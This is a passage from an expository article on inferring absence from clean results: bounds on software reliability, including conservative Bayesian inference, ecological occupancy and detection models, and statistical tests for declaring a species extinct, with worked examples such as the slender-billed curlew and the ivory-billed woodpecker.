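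Finding and repairing faults during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six faults cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. At that pace, the program would reach the required reliability once testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

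Very slow systems are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate drops to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle about ten inputs a second, so testers cannot speed up their operation in this way.

Backup versions do not solve the problem either. Two programs written by separate teams would together be extremely reliable if they failed independently, but Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which they did not, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that does not assume independence. For a system that fails only when both of its components fail, the 95% limit on the failure probability is about 3 divided by the total number of clean component tests. If each component passes 1,500 tests, the limit is one in 1,000, whereas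 assuming independence and multiplying the two components' separate limits would give one in 250,000.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered the developers' record, mathematical proofs of correctness and combinations of evidence. They concluded that these could raise the justified level of reliability somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. For example, if a firm's last ten products all met the standard, the simplest calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. They recommended designing aircraft and plants so that safety does not depend on ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in every 10,000 times it had to act.

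### Conservative Bayesian inference

Even that more modest level was disputed at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the argument at one stage seemed to be that fairly high confidence in one in 10,000 justified claiming one in 1,000 and treating that as certain.

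They investigated whether such reasoning is ever sound. It seldom is when it rests on prior belief alone. To treat a failure rate of one in 1,000 as a safe figure, the experts would need to be 99.91% confident that the true rate is no worse than one in 10,000, because in the worst case the remaining 0.09% is the probability that the software fails every time. But software that always fails would fail on its first demand, so once the software has run without failing for a while, the worst case is much less severe.

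This is the idea behind *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and colleagues have developed. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can justify. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a belief, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. The method updates all of these priors on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

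Strigini and Povyakalo prove a theorem for an assessor who states only the probability p that a program has a fault, and has no view on how often a faulty program would fail. The program has handled n demands without failing, and the assessor wants to know the highest probability, consistent with p, that it will fail in the next n demands.

To begin with, let any faulty program have the same failure rate s. It survives n demands with probability x = (1 − s)ⁿ. To pass the first n demands and then fail during the next n, the program must be faulty, survive once and not survive again, which has probability px(1 − x). The probability of passing the first n demands is px + 1 − p. So, given the clean record, the probability of a failure is

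F = px(1 − x) / (px + 1 − p)

An assessor could instead spread the belief over many failure rates. The resulting F would be a weighted average of the values for the separate rates, so it could not exceed the largest of them. The worst prior therefore has only two points, one for a fault-free program and one for a faulty program with a single failure rate.

The remaining step is to find that rate. F is zero when x = 0, because such a program would have failed already, and zero when x = 1, because such a program never fails. The maximum lies between them, at x = √(1 − p)/(1 + √(1 − p)), where

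F = (1 − √(1 − p)) / (1 + √(1 − p))

For p = 10%, the worst-case probability of a failure is 2.6%. If the clean record is 1,000 demands long, this worst case comes from a prior in which a faulty program fails about once in 1,400 demands. Such a program has a 49% chance of passing the test and a 51% chance of failing in the next 1,000 demands. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a car model's safety system that has an even chance of being fault-free. After one clean year across the fleet, the worst-case chance of a second clean year is above 80%, and the formula gives 83%.

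With the same 10% prior and 1,000 clean demands, a uniform distribution for s gives a less than 0.006% chance of a failure in the next 1,000, over 400 times lower. This seemingly neutral distribution assumes that 90% of faulty programs fail on more than a tenth of demands. The test would almost certainly have exposed such programs, so the low figure comes mostly from that assumption.

The worst-case probability of failure also depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. With p = 10% and 1,000 clean demands, it is 0.4% for the next 100 demands, 2.6% for the next 1,000 and 7.3% for the next 10,000. It rises back towards 10% as the period gets longer, since the program may have a fault that causes failures too rarely for the test to find.

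A prior that is pessimistic for one purpose may be optimistic for another. The prior in the example above leaves a 5.1% probability that the program is faulty, but an assessor cannot quote that as a cautious estimate. Under the most pessimistic prior for that probability, faulty programs fail so rarely that the test could not find the fault, and the probability stays at 10%.

### Recent uses

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the method to systems that have just received safety approval. If the regulator is 99% sure that the chance of an accident is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and certain that it is at most 10⁻³, the upper bound on the risk of the next flight is about 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% chance that the safety claim is wrong, so replacing 10⁻⁹ with a smaller number would barely change the bound. Accident-free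 operation lowers the bound slowly. Starting from 80% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁵, an assessor needs 1,000 accident-free demands before the bound falls to 10⁻⁴.

In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) recommends adding a backup claim, a weaker limit that would still hold if the main one proved wrong. Safety analyses often contain material that would support one, though it seems superfluous to anyone who is certain of the main claim. A backup claim lowers the worst-case risk at the start of operation, when there is little failure-free experience to rely on.

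The newest applications are to self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes releasing vehicles in stages, where failure-free operation at each stage supports a worst-case prediction for a limited period ahead. Other work carries evidence from one software version to the next, so that each update doesn't reset the count of failure-free miles to zero.

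### The objection that worst-case priors are too pessimistic

Nobody believes the priors that this method uses, which put all of the probability on a few exact failure rates that change with the length of the test. They also require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many clean demands an assessor needs to be 99% sure that a program will handle 46 more without failing. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602. An assessor who agrees with the uniform prior only about the probabilities of three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, needs between 39,000 and 47,000. A regulator who insists on that much testing could keep a good system out of use for a long time.

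Bishop and colleagues concede part of the objection, accepting that their worst-case result is too cautious to represent what a real expert would think after a very long clean record. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that software fails at most five times in 10,000 demands. After 1,000 clean demands, the worst-case failure probability is 5.04 in 10,000, and further clean demands can never bring it below 5 in 10,000.

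They suggest also asking the expert how likely the software is to be free of faults. If the expert says 50%, the figure after 1,000 clean demands falls to 1.9 in 10,000. If the expert says 90%, it falls to 0.3 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to find this easier to judge than tiny failure rates, since a simple and carefully checked program may have no faults. Salako and Muhammad similarly answer that the method can be only as pessimistic as the stated beliefs and the test results allow. When the worst case is unacceptable, the assessor learns which further belief the safety claim depends on and can look for evidence for it.

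That is a good answer when approving a dangerous system would do far more harm than delaying a safe one. It is weaker when delay could also lead to deaths, for example if the new system would replace a more dangerous one. The method can also be too optimistic, because it takes the worst case only over the beliefs left unspecified. Its usual form assumes that tests are independent, that they represent real use and that the checker catches every failure. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

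The belief that a program may be fault-free needs evidence too. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest looking at earlier products from the same developers. Those products are known only to have passed close scrutiny and run for a long time without failing, so Strigini and Povyakalo treat their failure rate as close to zero rather than exactly zero. An assessor also can never be sure that the new program is like the old ones.

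## Surveying a site for a species that is hard to find

A tester who has found no faults in a single program cannot tell how often the tests would find a fault if there were one. An ecologist has the same difficulty with a single pond where nobody has ever seen a frog. But ecologists usually survey many ponds and see frogs at some. If they visit each pond several times, they can estimate how often a visit misses frogs that are there, without planting any.

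Suppose surveyors visit 100 ponds twice. They find frogs at 24 ponds on both visits, at 16 only on the first, at 16 only on the second, and at 44 on neither. The 40 ponds where they found frogs on the first visit certainly have them, and the second visit found them again at 24. One visit to a pond with frogs therefore finds them about 24/40, or 60%, of the time. If those 40 ponds are 60% of the ponds with frogs, then about 67 have frogs. The surveyors found them at only 56, so about 11 of the 44 ponds where they found none also have frogs, which gives each of those 44 about a one in four chance of having them.

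### The occupancy model

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, extended this reasoning to any number of visits. They write ψ for the prior probability that the species occupies a site. Ecologists use p, not s, for the sensitivity of one visit.

Surveyors record each site's history as a row of 1s and 0s. A site with the history 010 must be occupied, and the visits missed the species, found it and missed it again. The probability of this history is

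ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)

The history 000 can come about in two ways, because the species may have escaped all three visits or may not be there:

ψ(1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)

The likelihood of the whole survey is the product of the probabilities for all the sites, and a computer finds the values of ψ and p that maximize it. A cancelled visit adds no factor to the product, so it does not count as a visit that found nothing. The model can also let p vary with recorded conditions, such as air temperature.

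MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on records from volunteers who listened, three minutes at a time, for frogs and toads at wetlands around Washington and Baltimore. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%. The model estimated that the toads occupied 49% of sites, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. The volunteers heard spring peepers, a small frog, at 83% of sites, and the model estimated 85%, so the volunteers had probably missed very few of the sites that peepers occupied.

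In simulations, the estimates were reasonably accurate when p, the chance of detecting the species on one visit to an occupied site, was at least 0.3 and surveyors made at least five visits. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when p is below 0.15, there are fewer than seven visits and the estimated share of occupied sites is close to 100%. With so few detections, the model can hardly be used to distinguish a site where the species is absent from one where surveyors missed it on every visit.

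### What the estimate assumes

The model assumes that no site gains or loses the species between visits. If a pair of hawks abandons its nest halfway through the season, the model treats later visits that find nothing as failures to detect hawks that were still there. *Applied Raptor Ecology* warns that this can bias estimates of detection probability and make estimates of occupancy too high. MacKenzie and colleagues reduced the risk by using only the part of the season between the first and last detections of each species.

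Visits to an occupied site must also succeed or fail independently. *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* (Ahizi, Kouman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether repeated surveys made crocodiles warier, so that they dived before anyone could identify them. The team surveyed 38 sites in Côte d'Ivoire by spotlight on up to five consecutive nights. Repetition generally had no effect, though one of the two species may have been warier by the fourth night.

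Hiding can also make repeat visits less independent. *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes* (Ward, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reports that 16 radio-tracked grass snakes on Jersey spent 84% of their time in burrows or dense vegetation. If a snake stays underground for days, two visits in that period will both miss it, just as two hydrophone passes will both miss a dead beacon. Ward and colleagues left at least a week between visits. Longer gaps make the visits more independent, but they also give animals more time to move in or out of the site.

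The third assumption is that nobody reports the species where it is absent. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, found that even a low rate of false reports can badly distort the occupancy estimate. Suppose 10% of ponds have frogs, a visit detects them with probability 0.6, and 5% of visits to empty ponds produce a false report. The two-visit calculation then gives an occupancy of 29%. False reports seldom recur at the same pond, so they lower the estimate of p and raise the estimated number of occupied ponds that both visits missed. Royle and Link developed a version of the model that allows for false reports.

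### How many clean visits are enough

Surveyors often want to know how many clean visits would justify saying that a species is absent from a site. With no false reports, each clean visit multiplies the odds of presence by 1 − p. If α is the highest posterior probability of presence that they will accept, the number of visits N must satisfy

α/(1 − α) = ψ/(1 − ψ) × (1 − p)ᴺ

Taking logarithms and solving for N gives the formula in Wintle, Walshe and colleagues (2012), *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*:

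N = [log(α/(1 − α)) − log(ψ/(1 − ψ))] / log(1 − p)

Surveyors round N up to a whole number. A simpler rule, common in ecology, is log(α)/log(1 − p). Like the confidence figure that Voas and colleagues proposed for software, it ignores the prior, so with p = 0.33 and α = 0.05 it gives eight visits for every site. The table shows what the formula for N gives and what eight clean visits would achieve.

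| Prior probability of presence | Visits needed for a 5% posterior | Posterior after eight clean visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 13 | 27% |

The common rule gives the right answer when the prior probability of presence is about one half. In very good habitat, surveyors who follow it can say they are 95% sure the species is absent when the chance that it is present is still more than one in four. Wintle and colleagues call this mistake the "inverse fallacy", because the surveyors confuse the probability of a clean survey when the species is present with the probability that the species is present after a clean survey.

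They illustrate their formula with the cascade tree frog, which breeds in forest streams in eastern Australia. Surveyors visited 64 sites between 1995 and 1999, sometimes searching at night and sometimes leaving a machine to record calls. A night's search detected the frog with probability 0.56 and a night's recording with probability 0.35. The frog was much more likely to be present at large streams, especially those with palms. At the largest streams with palms, surveyors would need about nine clean searches or 18 clean recordings to be 95% sure that the frog was absent. By the formula, these numbers correspond to a prior probability of 98 or 99% that the frog was present.

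At a small stream where the prior probability that the species is present is 10%, one clean search is enough to make the surveyors 95% sure it is absent. If the prior is 5%, they are already that sure without searching. The arithmetic is correct, but the prior may be wrong, which makes this an uncomfortable basis for allowing construction. A regulator could reasonably require a minimum number of visits as well as a low posterior.

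The choice of prior also affects how many visits are needed. Wintle and colleagues consider a species with p = 0.3 that past records place at 10% of sites. To be 99% sure of its absence, surveyors need seven clean visits with that prior, and 13 if they start from 50% to seem neutral. Petitot, Manceau and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability*, based their prior for each amphibian species in southern France on a regional database, using the share of 122 known ponds with a sighting in the previous ten years. But people who contribute sightings also miss animals, so such a prior is likely to be too low and lead to too few visits. McBride and Smith (2011), in *Comparing two methods of calculating the probability of absence*, discuss using a range of priors instead, which produces a range of posteriors.

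Wintle and colleagues treat α, which the formula does not determine, as a social and political choice that depends on the consequences of wrongly declaring a species absent. For an endangered animal on a building site, a mistake could mean losing a population.

### Fewer covers, more visits

Surveyors can also make fewer visits if each one is more likely to detect the species if it is there. Ward and colleagues looked for grass snakes on Jersey by walking fixed routes and lifting artificial covers, such as roofing felt and corrugated tin, that they had laid out as shelter for snakes. They checked covers 12,335 times and made 51 observations of grass snakes, about three quarters of them under a cover.

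With 95 covers, the study's average, the chance of finding snakes on one visit to an occupied site (p) was 0.33, and the study reports that seven visits without a sighting give 95% confidence that snakes are absent. With ten covers, the number used by Jersey's volunteer monitoring scheme, p fell to 0.19 and the number of visits needed rose to 15. These visit estimates were very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 12 with 95 covers and from 7 to 30 with ten. The scheme's volunteers might visit a site only four times, and at p = 0.19 all four visits would miss the snakes at 43% of occupied sites.

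These visit counts come from the common rule. For p = 0.33 the rule gives 7.5 visits, so seven visits fall slightly short of 95%. Ward and colleagues had chosen promising sites and estimated that the average site had a 67% chance of being occupied. With that prior, the formula from Wintle and colleagues requires ten visits with 95 covers and 18 visits with ten covers.

### When some sites are harder to survey than others

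So far we have assumed that p is the same at every site, apart from differences that surveyors can measure. Unmeasured differences can make a clean result look like much stronger evidence than it is.

Suppose 60 of 100 ponds have frogs. The chance p that a visit finds them is 0.9 at 30 of these ponds and 0.1 at the other 30. The first visit finds frogs at 27 easy ponds and 3 hard ones. The second finds them again at about 25 of those 30 ponds. Surveyors would therefore estimate that p is 0.82 and that only 37 ponds are occupied. The true average of p is 0.5, but the ponds where surveyors have already seen frogs are mostly easy ones, so the detection rate there overstates the survey's power to find frogs.

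The error is even larger for a pond with two clean visits. The constant-p model gives it a 1.8% chance of having frogs, but the true figure is 38%, because the survey misses frogs at about 25 occupied ponds, nearly all of them hard ones. As with repeated software tests of uncertain sensitivity, the average of (1 − p)ᴺ is higher than the value calculated from the average p. The surveyors would not notice anything wrong, since a constant p of 0.82 and an occupancy of 37% predict exactly the numbers of ponds they see with zero, one and two detections.

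Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen (2022), in *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity*, prove that ignoring such variation leads to underestimates of occupancy. For surveys that count animals, they show that the estimate comes out at roughly ρψ instead of ψ, where

ρ = 1 / [1 + σ²/(2(e^μ − 1 − μ))]

Here μ is the average number of detections at an occupied site over the whole survey, and σ² is the variance between sites in the expected number of detections. If both are 1, the estimate is about 59% of the true occupancy, and if both are 4, it is about 96%. Variation between sites lowers the estimate most when surveyors seldom detect the species.

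The probability of detecting a species on a visit, p, often varies because some sites have more animals than others. If a visit detects each animal independently with probability r, it detects at least one of n animals with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1, this is 0.1 at a site with one animal and 0.65 at a site with ten. The populations closest to dying out are therefore the easiest to miss. In *Estimating abundance from repeated presence–absence data or point counts*, Royle and Nichols (2003) built a model in which the number of animals varies randomly between sites and p varies with it. For the hermit thrush, a North American songbird, the model raised the estimated occupancy from 42% to 49%.

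A more flexible model does not always solve the problem. *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Royle, 2006) gives an example in which the species occupies 75% of sites and the detection probability is usually low but varies between sites. Two models that assume different shapes for this variation predict almost the same survey results after five visits, yet one estimates occupancy at 62% and the other at 91%. Surveying 200 sites would give practically no power to distinguish either model from the true one.

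Royle found the same ambiguity in real data on tree swallows. Observers visited 50 stops along a road 11 times each within about a month, and recorded swallows at 29 of them. The model with a constant detection probability p fitted badly. Three models with a varying p fitted about equally well, but gave occupancy estimates of 67%, 78% and 92%, so a stop where no swallows were recorded in 11 visits had a 20%, 47% or 80% chance, respectively, of having them. For blue jays on the same route, p seemed to vary little, and most of the models agreed closely.

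Royle concludes that ecologists should deal with variation when they design a survey, rather than rely on complicated models afterwards. They can standardise the method, record whatever affects detection, and raise the detection probability, p. On Jersey, differences in the number of covers explained much of the variation, with estimates of p ranging from 0.18 at a site with six covers to 0.92 at one with 436. Petitot and colleagues combined listening for calls, searching by torchlight and netting, which raised the estimated p to at least 0.98 for seven of their eight species on the best date for each. When p is that high everywhere, any hidden variation in it must be small.

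Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013) doubt that adjusting for missed animals is worthwhile. In *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, they argue that when detection depends on an unknown number of animals, the adjusted estimate can be as misleading as the raw one, and nobody can tell how large the bias is. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, including MacKenzie and Wintle, call this conclusion poorly founded in their reply, *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* (2014). In the example of easy and hard ponds, the adjustment raises the occupancy estimate only from 35% to 37%, when the truth is 60%, so Welsh and colleagues are right that it can achieve little. But using the raw figure means assuming that p is 1, which is even further from the truth.

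### A survey with no detections anywhere

All of these methods require surveyors to find the species at some sites. If they never find it, ecologists are in the same position as the software tester and have to get p from another source.

This happened in the American search for *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* (Bsal), a fungus that has killed large numbers of salamanders in Europe. Teams collected 11,189 skin swabs from amphibians between 2014 and 2017, at 594 sites in 35 US states and at one location in Mexico. Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020) report in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey* that none tested positive.

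The survey could miss the fungus in two ways. A swab from an infected animal might test negative, or the team might catch only uninfected animals at an infected site. Based on earlier research, Waddle and colleagues took the probability that a swab from an infected animal tests positive, p, to be 0.75. If a share θ of the animals at a site are infected, a random animal tests positive with probability θp, and N animals all test negative with probability (1 − θp)ᴺ. This is about 0.1 for θ = 10% and N = 30, so testing 30 animals per site would detect the fungus at about 90% of sites where 10% of animals are infected. Teams aimed for 30 animals per site but reached that at only 184 of the 594 sites.

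The formula for repeated software tests also gives the posterior for a clean site, with ψ as the prior and θp as the sensitivity of one swab. If θ = 10%, clean swabs from 30 animals lower a prior of 5% to 0.5%. Waddle and colleagues tried values of ψ and θ from 5% to 95%, and the average posterior was close to zero for most combinations. The exceptions were those in which the fungus is at most sites but infects few animals at each. For instance, if ψ = 95% and θ = 5%, the posterior after 30 clean swabs is still 86%.

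That calculation keeps ψ fixed and treats each site separately, although clean results at hundreds of sites are also evidence about ψ. If the fungus had been at every site and had infected one animal in 1,000, the chance of all 11,189 swabs being clean would have been 0.02%. A widespread but sparse infection is therefore much less plausible than the site-by-site figures suggest. The survey is less able to rule out a fungus that is at very few sites. If prevalence at infected sites is 10%, clean results at the 184 well-sampled sites alone imply, with 95% confidence, that the fungus is at no more than about 1.8% of similar sites. Teams chose places where they thought the fungus was most likely to arrive, so this limit applies to the rest of the country only if they judged the risk correctly.

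Both results also depend on the borrowed value of p. The laboratory ran known amounts of the fungus's DNA alongside the samples. These served as planted cases for the DNA test, but they did not show how well a swab picks up the fungus from a wild animal's skin. If p were 0.075 instead of 0.75, the 0.02% chance would become 43%.

Even a perfect survey would not rule out Bsal arriving later through the pet trade, so testing has continued. The US Geological Survey's *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) Surveillance* reports more than 15,000 samples from 39 states since 2016, still with no detections. According to *Pathogen Alert* (2025), from the conservation group PARC, salamanders in a private collection fell ill in November 2025, and laboratories had ruled out Bsal but not yet identified the cause.

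## Declaring a species extinct

A species becomes extinct when its last member dies. People almost never witness that death, so biologists have to infer extinction from a lack of sightings. Frog surveyors could learn from other ponds how often a visit misses frogs, but biologists have no such comparison for a missing species, because there is only one of it and nobody knows whether it is alive.

A species usually becomes rare before it dies out, so sightings may stop years before the last animal dies. The number of people looking also changes over the decades. Both affect how surprising a long gap in sightings would be if the species were still alive.

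For most species, the main evidence is a *sighting record*, a list of the dates when people collected specimens, took photographs or reported seeing the species. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024) reviews the statistical methods for analysing these records. Most of the methods build on a test that Andrew Solow published in 1993.

### Solow's test

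Suppose that naturalists have looked for a beetle since year 0. They have seen it n times, most recently in year t, and it is now year T. The test starts from the assumptions that the beetle is still alive and that sightings are equally likely at any time. Each sighting then falls before t with probability t/T. If the sightings are independent, all n of them fall before t with probability

(t/T)ⁿ

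If a beetle is still alive and equally likely to be seen at any time in a century, the probability that all ten sightings fall in the first 70 years is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. A researcher using the conventional 5% cut-off would reject the assumption that the beetle is alive. With only three sightings, the probability would be 34%, and the same 30-year gap would be very weak evidence of extinction.

McCrea and colleagues explain that if the record begins with the first sighting instead of an independently chosen date, that sighting is excluded and the count n falls by one. Several reports from the same place on the same day may amount to one sighting. Hunting records cause a different problem, because each animal killed leaves fewer to be seen later. Many records of the thylacine, an extinct Australian marsupial, may come from bounties paid for killing them.

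Reading the 2.8% as the probability that the beetle is alive would repeat the inverse fallacy. To get that probability, Solow also calculated how well extinction explains the record.

If sightings occur at a constant rate m, the likelihood of the record for a living beetle is mⁿe^(−mT). Nobody knows m, so Solow averaged over it with a prior proportional to 1/m, which gives a result proportional to 1/Tⁿ. If the beetle died out in year x, sightings could occur only until then, and the result is proportional to 1/xⁿ. With every extinction date from 0 to T equally likely beforehand, the likelihood for an extinct beetle is the integral of 1/xⁿ from t to T, divided by T. The first likelihood divided by the second is the *Bayes factor*:

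B = (n − 1) / [(T/t)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1]

The posterior odds that the beetle is alive are the prior odds multiplied by B, which is 0.38 here. This is much weaker evidence of extinction than it might seem from the 2.8%. Extinction does not explain the record well either, since 70% of the possible extinction dates come before the last sighting.

| Prior probability that the beetle is alive | Posterior |
|---|---|
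| 90% | 77% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 10% | 4% |

A researcher who started with even odds that the beetle was alive would therefore still give it a better than one in four chance of being alive, even though Solow's test on its record rejects survival at the 5% level.

### Changes in numbers and in searching

The assumption of a constant sighting rate matters even more than the prior. If the rate changes, the share of all expected sightings that would have fallen before t replaces t/T. The table shows this calculation for the beetle's ten sightings.

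| Sighting rate if the beetle is alive | Chance that all ten fall in the first 70 years |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2.8% |
| Halves every 20 years | 54% |
| Triples after year 70 because more people search | 0.03% |

A 30-year gap is expected if the beetle has been getting steadily rarer, but it is almost impossible to reconcile with survival if people have been searching harder than ever. Solow published a version of the test for declining populations, also in 1993, and later statisticians allowed for changes in collecting effort. But no one can tell from a sighting record alone which version of the test is right, since fewer beetles and fewer searchers both produce fewer sightings.

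Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, doubt that it is safe to assume a constant or declining rate, especially for an invasive species whose numbers may be growing. They modelled survival and detection separately, using a sparse record of fox carcasses. According to McCrea and colleagues, allowing for more complex population changes made it less certain whether the foxes had persisted.

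McCrea and colleagues generally advise against running several methods on one species. They recommend choosing a method based on what is known about how people collected the sightings. This keeps researchers from picking whichever method gives the answer they want. But when nobody knows how the species' numbers or the search effort have changed, reporting only one method's result hides an uncertainty that can be as large as the one in the table.

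### The slender-billed curlew

The slender-billed curlew was a migratory wading bird that nested in north-western Siberia and Kazakhstan and spent the rest of the year in places as far apart as Morocco and the Middle East. CMS's *Slender-billed Curlew Officially Declared Extinct* (2025), a statement from the secretariat of the UN convention on migratory species, gives the last confirmed sighting as 25 February 1995, at Merja Zerga in Morocco. Five months earlier, the estimated population had been about 50. Years of searching after that sighting found no more birds.

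In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, declared the slender-billed curlew extinct (IUCN, *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally*, 2025). A species is listed as Extinct only if there is no reasonable doubt that its last individual has died.

Whether 30 years without a confirmed sighting removes reasonable doubt about the bird's extinction depends on how often people would have seen it if it had survived. Suppose, for illustration, that a population of 50 birds would produce an average of one confirmed sighting every five years. If the population stayed at 50, the expected number of sightings in 30 years would be six, and the chance of none would be e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. If the population instead halved every ten years, leaving about six birds in 2025, and sightings fell in proportion, the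 expected number would drop to 2.5 and the chance of none would rise to 8%.

With a prior of 50%, the chance that such a dwindling population is still alive would be 7%. The prior should probably be lower than 50%, because a population of 50 could not withstand much hunting or habitat loss, and according to CMS both were almost certainly major causes of the decline. If the population had only a 10% chance of surviving until 2025 to begin with, the lack of sightings reduces that chance to 0.9%.

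The weak point in this reasoning is the assumed rate of one confirmed sighting every five years. If the rate were only one every 20 years, the dwindling population would have a 53% chance of producing no confirmed sightings, and the lack of sightings would be poor evidence of extinction. The bird could be hard to identify because it looked like a small Eurasian curlew, which is a common species. But it migrated through many countries every year, which gave birdwatchers repeated chances to see it, and organised searches raised those chances further. Observers would have far fewer chances to see a non-migratory animal in a remote forest.

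### The ivory-billed woodpecker

The ivory-billed woodpecker lived in the swamp forests of the south-eastern United States, where a few birds would be difficult to find. The last sighting that ornithologists generally accept was in 1944. People have reported the bird many times since, most famously in Arkansas in 2004, but none of the evidence has convinced everyone. The pileated woodpecker looks similar, is much more common, and is easily mistaken for it.

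Accepting one late sighting can reverse the result of Solow's test. A simplified record from 1900 to 2025 might have ten sightings, the last in 1944. The chance of an 81-year gap after the last sighting is then (44/125)¹⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Adding one sighting in 2004 shortens the gap to 21 years and raises the chance to (104/125)¹¹, or 13%.

Statisticians have tried to avoid an all-or-nothing choice by modelling mistaken reports. While the species survives, uncertain reports include both genuine sightings and mistakes, but after extinction they are all mistakes. Suppose mistaken reports arrive once every two years and surviving woodpeckers would add one genuine report every ten years. The yearly rate is then 0.6 if the species survives and 0.5 if it is extinct, so each report multiplies the odds of survival by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If mistaken reports arrive only once every 50 years, the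 multiplier is 0.12/0.02, or 6. A period without reports lowers the odds of survival.

McCrea and colleagues describe two models of this kind that researchers applied to the woodpecker. In one, sightings that are certain and uncertain sightings that are genuine come from the same process. In the other, they come from independent processes. The models gave different answers about whether the bird was extinct, and a few sightings strongly influenced each answer. Researchers cannot tell from the sighting record alone which model is correct.

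Grading the sightings more finely has not solved this. *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* describes a scheme that sorts sightings into physical evidence (such as specimens and uncontroversial photographs), reports that experts accept, and reports they dispute. According to McCrea and colleagues, *Are extinction opinions extinct?* (Lee, Bowman and Roberts, 2017) found that experts' reliability scores hardly affected the conclusions, and that simply dividing sightings into certain and uncertain was more useful. The study also found in records of lions that a change in the quality of sightings may not mark the time of extinction. Scores can also be circular. An expert who already thinks the woodpecker died out in the 1940s will give a 2004 report a low score, and a model that uses the score will then count the expert's prior belief as evidence.

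The woodpecker's legal status reflects the same dispute. In 2021 the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed removing the woodpecker from the endangered species list on the grounds that it was extinct. In 2023 the agency removed 21 other species for the same reason but postponed its decision on the woodpecker.

### Adding evidence about threats

A sighting record leaves out much of what biologists know about why a species disappeared. In 2017 a group of researchers published three papers, all titled "Inferring extinctions", that set out a way to include that knowledge. The Red List guidelines from IUCN (2024) now use a threats model together with a records and surveys model to choose between Extinct and Critically Endangered (Possibly Extinct), a label for species that are probably extinct.

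Threats can cause an extinction only if they are severe enough to wipe out the species where they occur and they reach its whole range. If an assessor gives the first condition a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.8 given the first, the probability of extinction based on threats alone is 72%. An island bird that nests on the ground may be almost certain to die out once rats have spread everywhere. For a forest bird that has lost 90% of its habitat, the remaining 10% matters more than the average severity of the damage.

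The same reasoning applies to pest eradication. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, imagine two islands where managers try to poison all the rats. The bait covers all of one island but leaves large gaps on the other. If equally thorough searches then find no rats on either, the fully baited island is still more likely to be free of them.

Surveys provide separate evidence if people searched in the right habitat and season. If the threats to a species suggest a 28% chance that it is still alive, and surveys with a combined sensitivity of 0.8 do not find it, the chance falls to 7%. This calculation assumes that the assessor has not used the same fact twice. Someone who lowers the initial estimate because nobody has seen the species for decades cannot also count those decades as a clean survey.

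### Species that reappeared

Some species that seemed lost have turned up again. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* (Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues, 2020) describes a snail from the Seychelles that nobody had recorded since 1997. Systematic surveys for the snail in 2005 and 2006 failed to find it, but it reappeared in 2014.

If each of the two surveys had a sensitivity of 0.8 and they missed independently, finding no snails would have reduced a 50% prior probability that the species survived to 4%. If the snails had become so scarce that each survey had a sensitivity of 0.2, the probability would have fallen only to 39%, even if the surveyors had searched equally hard.

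Rediscoveries show that biologists sometimes give up on living species, but the proportion of lost species that reappear is not the error rate. It leaves out species that were alive when biologists gave up on them but were never found again, including any that have since died out. It also depends on how much people keep searching, which they are more likely to do for a spectacular bird than for a snail.

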